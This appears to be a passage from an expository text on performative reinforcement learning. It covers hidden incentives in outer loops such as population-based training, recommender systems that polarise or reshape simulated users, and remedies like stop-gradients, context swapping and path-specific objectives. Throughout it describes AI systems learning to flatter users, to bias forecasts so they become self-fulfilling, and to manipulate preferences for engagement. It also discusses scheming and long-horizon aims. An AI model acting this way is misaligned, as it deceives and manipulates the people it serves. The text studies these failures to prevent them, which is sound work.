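Basu and colleagues treat performative optimality as the goal and stability as a compromise. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* calls the optimal policy "desired" and the stable one "suboptimal". This is correct by the definition of the objective, and the bank example supports it well. If lending makes a community more prosperous and more creditworthy, a bank that ignores the effect lends too little, and everyone is worse off. The second flattery example also supports it, since a chatbot trained on the naive gradient would flatter the sceptical users twice as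 often as one trained on the full gradient.

But the response terms by construction reward the policy for changing the environment, which here is people. In the first flattery example, full flattery earns 0.9 only because users have changed. Users who had not yet got used to it would rate it 0.4, below the 0.6 they gave to candour. The full gradient counts the whole rise from 0.4 to 0.9 as an improvement, whether users have discovered that they like encouragement or have lost the ability to tell when their work is bad.

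Something similar happens even when the objective is accuracy. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) studies a forecaster who announces the probability of an event and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. The paper splits the expected penalty into two parts: the gap between the forecast and the true probability, and the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect forecast. Ordinarily the forecaster can reduce only the first. If people respond to the forecast, the forecaster can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

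Suppose an event has a baseline probability of 70%, and the announced forecast has a 30% weight in determining the actual probability, as with a placebo effect. An honest forecast of 70% matches the actual probability and has an expected penalty of 0.21. By Tsoy and colleagues' formula, a forecast of 85% has the lowest expected penalty. It raises the actual probability to 74.5%, so the forecast is wrong by more than ten points, but the expected penalty falls to 0.201. Once the forecast's weight reaches one half, the best strategy is to announce that the event is certain.

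As with flattery, the result reverses when people react against the forecast. If the 30% influence is in the opposite direction, as when drivers avoid a road that the forecast calls clear, a forecaster who repeats the old figure of 70% will be wrong by 12 points, and one who accounts for the response will be wrong by less than 3. Tsoy and colleagues find more generally, in their one-period model, that optimising for the response makes forecasts more biased when people follow them and less biased when people react against them.

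A designer who wants the honest forecast can get it by deliberately leaving the response out of the gradient. A stop-gradient is an operation in machine-learning software that treats a quantity as a constant during differentiation. Applying it to the event's probability leaves an update that moves the forecast towards the frequency people currently observe. The update is zero only when the two are equal, so learning can stop only at a *fixed point*, a forecast that is true once people have reacted to it. In the placebo example, the only fixed point is 70%. The naive gradient amounts to a stop-gradient on $P_\theta$ and $r_\theta$, which training on real users applies by default.

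Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite a result from the original 2020 paper that, in the prediction setting, a stable model is nearly optimal when the loss has enough curvature and people respond weakly enough to the predictions. A designer can then leave out the response terms with almost no loss in accuracy, and training doesn't reward the forecaster for moving the outcome. The choice is harder when people respond strongly, because including the terms could improve accuracy more but could also lead the forecaster to steer the outcome more.

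A stop-gradient has limits as a safeguard. It does not address reactions within an episode, where the classical theorem already gives credit for changing the user. It also leaves hidden incentives in place, meaning ways to gain reward that the learning method does not learn to use. The naive learner at $p=0.3$ moves towards candour, for example, even though flattery would earn 0.9. And when there are several fixed points, a stop-gradient does not favour the honest one. Suppose a company uses the naive gradient to train two copies of the flattering chatbot on separate groups of users, starting one at $p=0.3$ and the other at $p=0.5$. The first becomes candid and earns 0.6, and the second becomes a flatterer and earns 0.9. If the company then keeps the copy with the better ratings, this outer loop selects the flatterer, even though neither training run contained a response term.

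## An agent that plays against its own past

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether an outer loop, like the choice between the two chatbot copies, can lead learners to change their environment for gain. Their main tests are small enough to follow every step by hand.

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender system causes one when it changes who visits a site or what visitors like. They presented the idea in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* at a workshop in 2019, shortly before the first paper on performative prediction.

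Such shifts can be welcome, as when drivers brake in response to a collision alarm and the predicted crash doesn't happen. But shifts can also be dangerous. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike cite a medical case in which asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia, but only because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to treat them less, the prediction would have become false.

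### The game

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Here a single agent plays against the choice it made one step earlier, and receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last step, defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But it also puts the agent in the top row for the next step, where every reward is 1 lower. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

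Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the experimenters want to train an agent that maximises only its present reward, and a cooperating agent gives up reward now to get a better environment later. A recommender system does something similar if it accepts fewer clicks this week to make its readers more predictable next week.

### Why the short-sighted learner defects

The agent can't observe its last choice. Its only parameter sets $q$, its probability of cooperating. It learns by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so each action gets credit only for the reward at the same step, as if each step were its own episode.

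Suppose $q$ is one half. The parameter update is then proportional to the reward times $\tfrac12$ if the agent cooperates and $-\tfrac12$ if it defects. After a past cooperation, this product is 0 for cooperating and −1/4 for defecting, an average of −1/8. After a past defection, it is −1/2 for cooperating and +1/4 for defecting, which also averages −1/8. Learning moves towards defection at the same average rate in both cases.

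The past choice adds either 1 or 0 to the reward, and that amount is fixed before the agent acts. It therefore works like one of Williams's baselines, making individual updates noisier without changing their average. The only reward difference that affects the average update is the 1/2 the agent gains immediately by defecting.

Joe Carlsmith was unsure about this step in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. He asked whether a policy that tends to put the agent in good situations might be reinforced because the rewards there are better than expected. Such rewards don't reinforce the policy in this game, because they strengthen whichever action the agent takes *now*, and that effect cancels across the two actions.

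If the agent keeps the same $q$ for a long time, its average reward is $(q-1)/2$, which rises with $q$ at a rate of +1/2. The learner's naive gradient with respect to $q$ is −1/2 because it leaves out the response term, which is +1. In the flattery example the two gradients disagreed only for part of the range, but here they point in opposite directions everywhere.

The experiments agreed with the theory. Without an outer loop, the agents almost never learned to cooperate.

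### Present, revealed and pursued

The incentive to cooperate exists throughout, since cooperating would raise the agent's total reward. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when the behaviour would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. They call it *pursued* if the learner ends up behaving that way.

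A familiar hidden incentive is to memorise the answers to a test set. This would raise a model's score, but developers keep the test set out of training, so the model never learns to do it.

The difference between a hidden incentive and an unpursued one matters in practice. If a recommender system leaves its readers' tastes alone, its learning method might never find the advantage in changing them, or it might find it with a bigger model or another month of training. In either case, the system behaves the same today. The environments are tiny so that the learner should have no trouble pursuing any incentive the method reveals.

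Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour. A news site might still change its readers' opinions just by showing them a good argument. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is usually better than rewarding the system for keeping opinions as they are, because that reward would also be an incentive to influence people.

A second test applies the same idea to prediction. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by keeping its predictions near zero.

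### Adding an outer loop

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, a DeepMind paper, introduced a popular way to tune training runs. The result of a run depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and trying settings one run at a time is slow. Population-based training tries many at once and moves effort towards the ones that are working. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it goes as follows:

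1. A population of learners trains in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment and with its own learning rate.
2. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the algorithm ranks the learners by their reward on the last step.
3. It copies the parameters and learning rates of the best fifth over those of the worst fifth.
4. It perturbs every learner's learning rate at random, and training resumes.

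The rewards are the same as before, and each learner still has a discount factor of 0, so future rewards don't count in its objective. Even so, agents in large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate, and the predictors in the second test learned to give up some immediate accuracy to make their later task easier.

Population size mattered because the learners start from random parameters. A population of 1,000 is likely to include some learners that cooperate unusually often, and copying spreads them, whereas a population of 10 may include none. The interval between rounds of copying also mattered because gradient updates push every learner towards defection, so a longer interval leaves fewer cooperators to copy.

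The ranking favours cooperation because each learner's own past choices created its environment. Once policies have settled, the average reward is $(q-1)/2$, so a frequent cooperator gets more than a frequent defector. The rewards being compared already include the response, as in a trial that gives users time to adapt, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute a response term.

Jaderberg and colleagues, who invented the method, intended something close to this. They point out that the measure used for ranking need not be differentiable or match the one that gradient descent improves. They see this as an advantage because developers can select directly for the result they care about. The outer loop can therefore also reward things that the gradient calculation leaves out.

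Population-based training is also a strong outer loop because it copies the parameters themselves, so a policy that happens to cooperate can spread through the population. Many other tuning methods only choose settings such as the learning rate, which affects cooperation only indirectly.

### Time and correlation

The cooperation may arise because the outer loop works on a longer time scale. If the interval is ten steps, most of the consequences of a learner's choices have arrived by the time the algorithm ranks that learner. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that applied REINFORCE to the sum of rewards over the interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

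That can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of *one* step. They propose correlation as a second mechanism. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is probably collecting the extra reward of 1 for past cooperation. An algorithm that ranks agents on a single reward will therefore tend to favour cooperators, even though cooperating now lowers that reward.

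They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and do no learning of their own. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2 while the rest earn 0, so the algorithm copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the original defector faces its own earlier defection and earns −1/2, while the new defector earns 1/2 and is copied back over the original. They end the published example there and say that the cycle repeats.

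The same rule removes the defectors within a few more steps. By the third step, both defectors are facing their own earlier defections and earning −1/2, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The algorithm then copies cooperators over defectors, and by the sixth step all five agents are cooperating again. By contrast, a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first step, against −1/2 for everyone else, and is overwritten immediately. With a one-step interval, selection is better at preserving cooperation than at starting it, which fits the finding that large and varied populations cooperate more.

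### A learner that fails without an outer loop

Correlation can also undo short-sightedness in a single learner. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the reward each action brings and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of 0, the estimate is the average reward the action has earned so far. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect.

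But an agent that mostly repeats itself doesn't sample the four rewards equally often. In the experiment, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, and in 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In the failing runs, the estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07. Given the reward table, this means roughly 93% of its cooperations followed a cooperation, but only about 43% of its defections did.

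This balance maintains itself. When the agent occasionally defects at random after cooperating, it earns 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time, so the estimate falls until the agent goes back to cooperating.

This failure was less common than the headline figure suggests. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, Q-learning failed 10 times. It failed only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of having defected and earned −1/2; without that start, it always learned to defect. But when runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, agents were still cooperating at the end, so a discount factor of 0 evidently doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

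### What a learner can converge to

Bell and colleagues studied learners of this kind in general, in environments that depend on the policy. They model Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box contains \$1,000 and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if, and only if, it expected you to take only that box.

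*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the difficulty as a conflict between two principles. Dominance favours taking both boxes, because that gets you \$1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Maximising expected utility favours taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find it full.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $q$ with which the agent takes one box. Taking one box has an expected reward of $10q$, and taking both has $10q+5$. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past and has been cooperating with probability $q$, its expected reward is $q-1$ for cooperating and $q-\tfrac12$ for defecting. Multiplying these rewards by ten and adding ten gives the rewards in Newcomb's problem. For an agent that learns slowly, the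 two problems are therefore the same, except that memory replaces the predictor.

Their central theorem applies to a learner whose value estimates become accurate and which eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If its policy converges, the limit must be a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best available for an agent following that policy. This corresponds closely to a performatively stable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which earns 5. Such a learner therefore cannot converge to the optimal policy of always taking one box, which earns 10.

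The Q-learners that kept cooperating don't contradict the theorem, because they never stopped exploring and their policies never settled. Bell and colleagues also derive conditions on how often such agents can take each action in the long run, even when the policy keeps changing. Those conditions do not rule out an agent that takes one box almost all the time but repeatedly takes both for short periods, which is roughly how the cooperating Q-learners behaved.

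If small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts you will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick at random with equal probability. A learner that always favours the action with the higher estimate never randomises equally, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which a standard learner that does randomise moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close, and they prove that its policy almost surely never converges.

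Their simulations suggest that cycling can happen in simple games. In one, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies its probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The agents kept switching their favourite action, at longer and longer intervals. The theorems don't cover policy gradients, but the calculation above shows that the naive gradient also leads to the ratifiable policy in the prisoner's dilemma.

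### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues built a crude model of a news site to see whether outer loops have the same effect in something closer to a real product. The model has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article that user will click and chooses one for the top position. Seeing the article makes that type of user slightly more interested in similar articles. They also become more likely to return if they liked the article and less likely if they didn't. The network is trained only to predict clicks.

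They ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommender systems, and compared ordinary training with a reduced form of population-based training. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate systems with copies of the most accurate ones, without changing any settings.

The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in who came to the site and what they wanted to read. Users' interests ended up further from where they started. In a typical run, one type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

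A more accurate system might change its users more just because it learns faster, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same level of accuracy. Systems with the outer loop changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

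That is plausible, but comparing systems at equal accuracy can be misleading here. Users of a single type are easier to predict than a mixture, so part of a system's accuracy may come from the shift, and two equally accurate systems may differ in skill. The simulation is also weak evidence for the size of the effect on real news sites. Krueger and colleagues wrote the users' reactions into it, and the pattern held only when the types of user started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The useful finding is that adding selection made the users change more when both groups of systems had the same users and the same measure of success.

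### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which keeps one copy of the environment for each learner but moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the extra 1 now goes to whichever learner arrives next. The outer loop ranks learners against each other, so cooperating hurts a learner's rank both by lowering its own score and by raising a competitor's.

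Swapping also deals with correlation, because the state a learner finds no longer results from its own last choice. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in all 30 runs. It worked less well for 10 learners with a one-step interval, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

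Under population-based training, swapping had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far users of the simulated news site changed, even though the site, with 20 learners and an interval of ten steps, met the condition about not returning to the same copy. Krueger and colleagues believe the method suits this environment poorly because the copies diverge. After a while, one copy has mostly readers of one type and another has readers of a different type, so the best recommendations differ, and a system that keeps moving between copies has trouble learning any of them. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly slowed learning.

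A real company would have the same difficulty and some others. It would need many separate groups of users who don't influence one another, and each group would have to put up with a product that kept changing.

### How far training reaches

These experiments bear on whether training can reward a model for effects that come after an episode ends. A model's actions do affect its later rewards, but Carlsmith thinks people often move too quickly from this to the conclusion that training must reward such effects. He separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive* episode is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as a chess game or a conversation. The *incentivized* episode is the span of time over which an action's consequences can affect the gradient. In a training run that lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, and it may be as short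 as a single step.

The two often coincide, but one has to look at the training process to find out. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, but by default training also rewards computation at one token that helps to predict later ones, so each prediction isn't a separate episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a practical definition of an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the work and the check are different episodes even when they appear in the same transcript. A single reward for work spread over many transcripts would make all of that work one episode.

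Developers sometimes deliberately extend training across several attempts at a task. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a language model attempts the same task several times and sees the record of all its earlier attempts, so it can learn from them without any change to its parameters. The environment resets between attempts, so only information carries over. If the task involved a real user, who does not reset, and the reward covered all the attempts, training would also credit the model for changing that user in early attempts.

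Other developers shorten the agent's time horizon. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so that it doesn't learn multi-step plans that exploit flaws in the reward. An overseer supplies the foresight by approving actions that seem likely to turn out well, without waiting to see the results. This deliberately hides the incentive to pursue later rewards. The news simulation suggests that the method could fail if developers trained several such agents and kept the one with the best long-run results, because they would again be selecting for those results.

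A model trained with a short incentivized episode can still learn long-term aims. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since that aim could earn just as much reward during training. Training would have put no pressure on the model either to adopt the longer-term aim or to drop it.

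Carlsmith also considers the informal outer loop in which researchers try different methods and keep what works best. He expects it to be so much weaker than gradient descent that one can ignore it when estimating how likely a model is to scheme. The prisoner's dilemma gives this some support, since small populations and long intervals produced little cooperation, and a company choosing between a few releases a year has few candidates and long gaps between them. But a company that builds its next model on its most popular release copies parameters as well as settings. The release decisions behind ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 and Meta's social chatbots are examples of such outer loops, and they select on the behaviour of users who have already had time to react.

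## Recommender systems that change what users want

In the simulated news site, an outer loop made recommender systems change their readers more. A recommender trained over many steps can learn to change its users without an outer loop, because the policy gradient already credits early recommendations with the later clicks they cause. Two early simulations, from 2021 and 2022, tested whether recommenders would learn to do this.

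### Two simulated audiences

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user's preferences are three click probabilities, one for each type of source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The system doesn't observe these probabilities, only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

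Preferences change by a single rule, loosely based on evidence that seeing opposing views can polarise people on social media. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies the user's probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and centrists' preferences don't change.

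Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles earns $30\times0.4=12$ clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles at the start earn only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the user's probability of clicking left-wing articles to the ceiling, so the 23 left-wing articles that follow earn 17.25, for a total of about 18. A system that counted only the next click would never begin this way, because each right-wing article earns at least 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing article would at the same step.

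Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with a discount factor of 0.999, using table-based Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. Policy gradients aim at the same long-run reward, but may settle on a worse policy. With left-wing users, the learned policy spent roughly the first quarter of the 30 steps on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing articles for another quarter, and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the system could not change, mostly got what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with four kinds of user that were absent from training.

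Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs in some state from the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. They did not train that second policy, although the centrists serve as a partial check. They compared the recommender with a simpler one that picks sources at random for ten steps and then stays with whichever has had the highest click rate. The simpler recommender earned about as much reward, which they take as a sign that good rewards were available without tampering. This is only partly convincing, because a third of the random articles come from the side opposed to a partisan user, so the simpler recommender also polarises users and gets some of its reward from doing so.

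*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures how far simulated users' preferences move under recommenders trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions, and most users start with a preference near 130°. Users tend to choose items whose direction is close to their preference. At each of ten steps, they also move towards preferences that would be easier to satisfy given what they expect the system to show, while keeping some attachment to their current ones. Users with preferences near 80° and 270° choose less randomly than others, so the system can get more engagement from them.

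One recommender maximised engagement over all ten steps, and another maximised it over only the next step. To judge the shift in preferences, the researchers rescored the items users had chosen by both their initial preferences and their "natural" preferences, those they would have developed with a random recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences |
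|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| All ten steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All ten steps, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the users' choices now had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. It moved most users into one region of preference space, and the short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

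The system in the last row was also rewarded for choices that scored well by users' initial and natural preferences. This kept users much closer to both, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system. The paper describes engagement as "slightly lower", but a company that depends on advertising would consider that a large drop.

A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. The model correctly ranked the long-horizon systems with and without the penalty, but it underestimated the harm. It scored the unpenalised system at 2.05 by natural preferences when the true score was −1.09, so a company that checked only whether the score was positive would have approved the system.

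In both simulations, the researchers wrote the users' weakness into the model. The results show that standard learners find such a weakness when it exists, but they are weak evidence of how often real audiences have one. By 2022, YouTube and Meta were already using reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the question was practical. The studies also left a gap in the theory, because Carroll, Dragan and colleagues hedged between initial and natural preferences. Their "natural" baseline is itself an influence, since a random feed moved the simulated users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

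### Which preferences should count

In 2024, Carroll, Foote and colleagues asked which preferences a system should serve when it can change the ones people judge it by. In their example, each exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 under Bob's original preferences and +100 under his preferences after conversion, and a step without exposure returns him to his original views. If doing nothing scores 0, the eight candidate answers give the following results for three exposures in a row.

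| Whose judgment counts | Score for three exposures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Changing him pays once the horizon is long enough |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Bob's as he would have been without the system | −300 | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
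| Bob's at each moment, if his preferences develop as they would have without the system | Ruled out | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Bob's now, for the next step only | −100 at the first step, so it never starts | Short-term tricks still pay |
| One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | −300 or +300 | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version of Bob, none worse off than without the system | Ruled out | One version's objection can block everything |

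A recommender trained on clicks over a long horizon is rewarded according to what users want at the time they click. This can give it an incentive to change what they want, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that the problem is fairly general. In a setting with two preference states and a permanent change from one to the other, suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it. Then for any long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the change.

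A shorter horizon removes that incentive but can create others, and no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes for only one step favors it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Judging recommendations by a user's initial preferences causes the reward lock-in that the therapy chatbot illustrated, and the system may act to keep those preferences in place. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and then loses interest, the best policy by his initial preferences is to convert him again. Collecting fresh ratings periodically may not help, because Bob, once converted, will ask for more conspiracy content.

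Judging a policy by someone's initial preferences can even favor changing those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. He won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he then rates every step at −10. Judging by natural preferences gives the same result, because Derek would have kept the ambition if left alone.

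The last answer in the table is Carroll, Foote and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all versions welcome, but in Bob's case it allows no influence.

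That is a good outcome for Bob, but the same numbers also describe a piano pupil who hates her first lesson and is glad of all the others. Every rule that protects Bob without a designer choosing the right version of him also denies the pupil her lessons. Somebody therefore has to judge whether coming to want conspiracy theories, or piano lessons, is a change for the better.

### Removing the path through preferences

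In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid judging which preferences are good by aiming for a system with no incentive to change preferences in any direction. They start from a causal diagram in which the recommendation affects the click both directly and through the user's preferences. The system can have an incentive to control those preferences only if some path leads from its action through them to the reward, so they propose training it as if that path were missing.

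Let $R(a,Z)$ be the reward for action $a$ when the user's preferences are $Z$, and let $Z(a)$ be the preferences that result from $a$. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of $R(a,Z(a))$. A path-specific objective replaces this with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a,\,Z(\bar a))\big]$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, such as a random recommendation. The system gets credit for suiting the user as the user would have been under the default, and none for making the user easier to suit.

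If the strong-left user's clicks were scored by their current preferences, showing seven right-wing articles would still lose 2.1 clicks. Every later left-wing article would count as 0.4 of a click however polarised the user had become, so the recommender would gain nothing by showing the right-wing articles first.

The system can still respond to changes it didn't aim for. In Farquhar and colleagues' toy example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long path unless the person ends up in the river by accident, in which case it takes the short one.

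This requires the designer to have a diagram of what affects what, a decision about which parts of the state are off limits, a way to measure those parts, and a model of how they would develop under the default. Beyond a single step, the designer cannot estimate the objective from experiments alone, because it concerns a user who has seen one series of recommendations but has the preferences that a different series would have produced, and no such user exists. A simulator can provide an estimate if its assumptions are right.

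Simpler versions freeze the preferences instead of predicting them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a system froze its model of a user at the start, someone who later became interested in politics on their own would keep getting very few political articles.

A more serious objection is that a system can change people without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. They applied it to the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing users the same topics.

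Armstrong and Gorman had made a related point in 2021. A system with no incentive to influence people may still do so systematically if their preferences are statistically related to its reward. For example, the articles that a user finds most interesting today may also be the ones that radicalise them, so the system would show those articles even if radicalising the user did not increase its reward.

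Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove.

### Users who train the algorithm

The simulated users change without meaning to, but real users also adapt on purpose because they know a system is learning from them. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry) models this as a repeated game. The platform commits to an algorithm, the user decides how to respond to recommendations, and the platform updates its beliefs about the user from the clicks. A *naive* user does whatever is most rewarding at the time, while a *strategic* user also considers how each click will affect later recommendations.

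In their example, a user enjoys four fifths of horror films and one fifth of comedies. The platform's model has only three kinds of users: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. If the user clicks on every film they like, the platform concludes that they like anything and recommends equal amounts of horror and comedy. The user then enjoys half of the recommendations. If the user instead ignores the comedies they would have liked, the feed becomes 99% horror and they enjoy about four fifths of it. The platform also gets more clicks.

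The problem appears when the platform considers a change. Suppose it wants to show fewer toxic films, many of which are horror. Its data suggest that this user never clicks on comedies, so it predicts that replacing horror with comedy would lose clicks. Under the new algorithm, though, the user might have no reason to hide a taste for comedy, and clicks could rise. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such predictions can be wrong about whether clicks will rise or fall. They also show that a more accurate set of user models can reduce the platform's payoff by removing a misunderstanding that the user was exploiting.

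Strategic users react to the policy itself, but their reactions can be a problem for the full gradient, which requires small changes in the policy to have proportionately small effects. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that a very small change in the algorithm can switch a strategic user to a quite different strategy. The gradient may not exist at such a point.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave this way, using a music player built for the study. It recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, so only the instructions differed. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, some participants were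 told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and some received no hint.

Participants given the hint about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those given the hint about listening time. The group without a hint fell in between. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

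Simple obedience doesn't explain all of this. The hint about listening time didn't mention ratings, yet it reduced them, though it may just have drawn attention away from the buttons. The promise of recommendations gave no clue about what the experimenters wanted, although it may have made people take the task more seriously. But if people were rating songs strategically to improve their recommendations, the hints should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that they did.

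They also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to algorithms or hide things from them in everyday life. About 47% described doing so. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so it is safer to say that many participants do this than that nearly half do. The individual answers are more informative. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others browse privately, keep several accounts, or avoid liking songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of them.

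A click therefore reflects partly what a user enjoys and partly how the user wants to influence later recommendations. In the experiment, one sentence of instructions changed the number of ratings by more than 80%, even though the player chose songs in the same way. On a real platform, a new algorithm may collect more likes because people prefer it, or because they dislike its choices and are working harder to correct them. In the second case, training with likes as the reward would favour an algorithm whose choices users dislike.

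Strategic clicks also make it harder to measure changes in what people want. The model that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained to infer preferences assumes that a choice depends only on the user's current preferences and the items on offer. If someone skips cat videos to stop them from taking over the feed, the model would wrongly infer that they have lost interest in cats.

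## Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up

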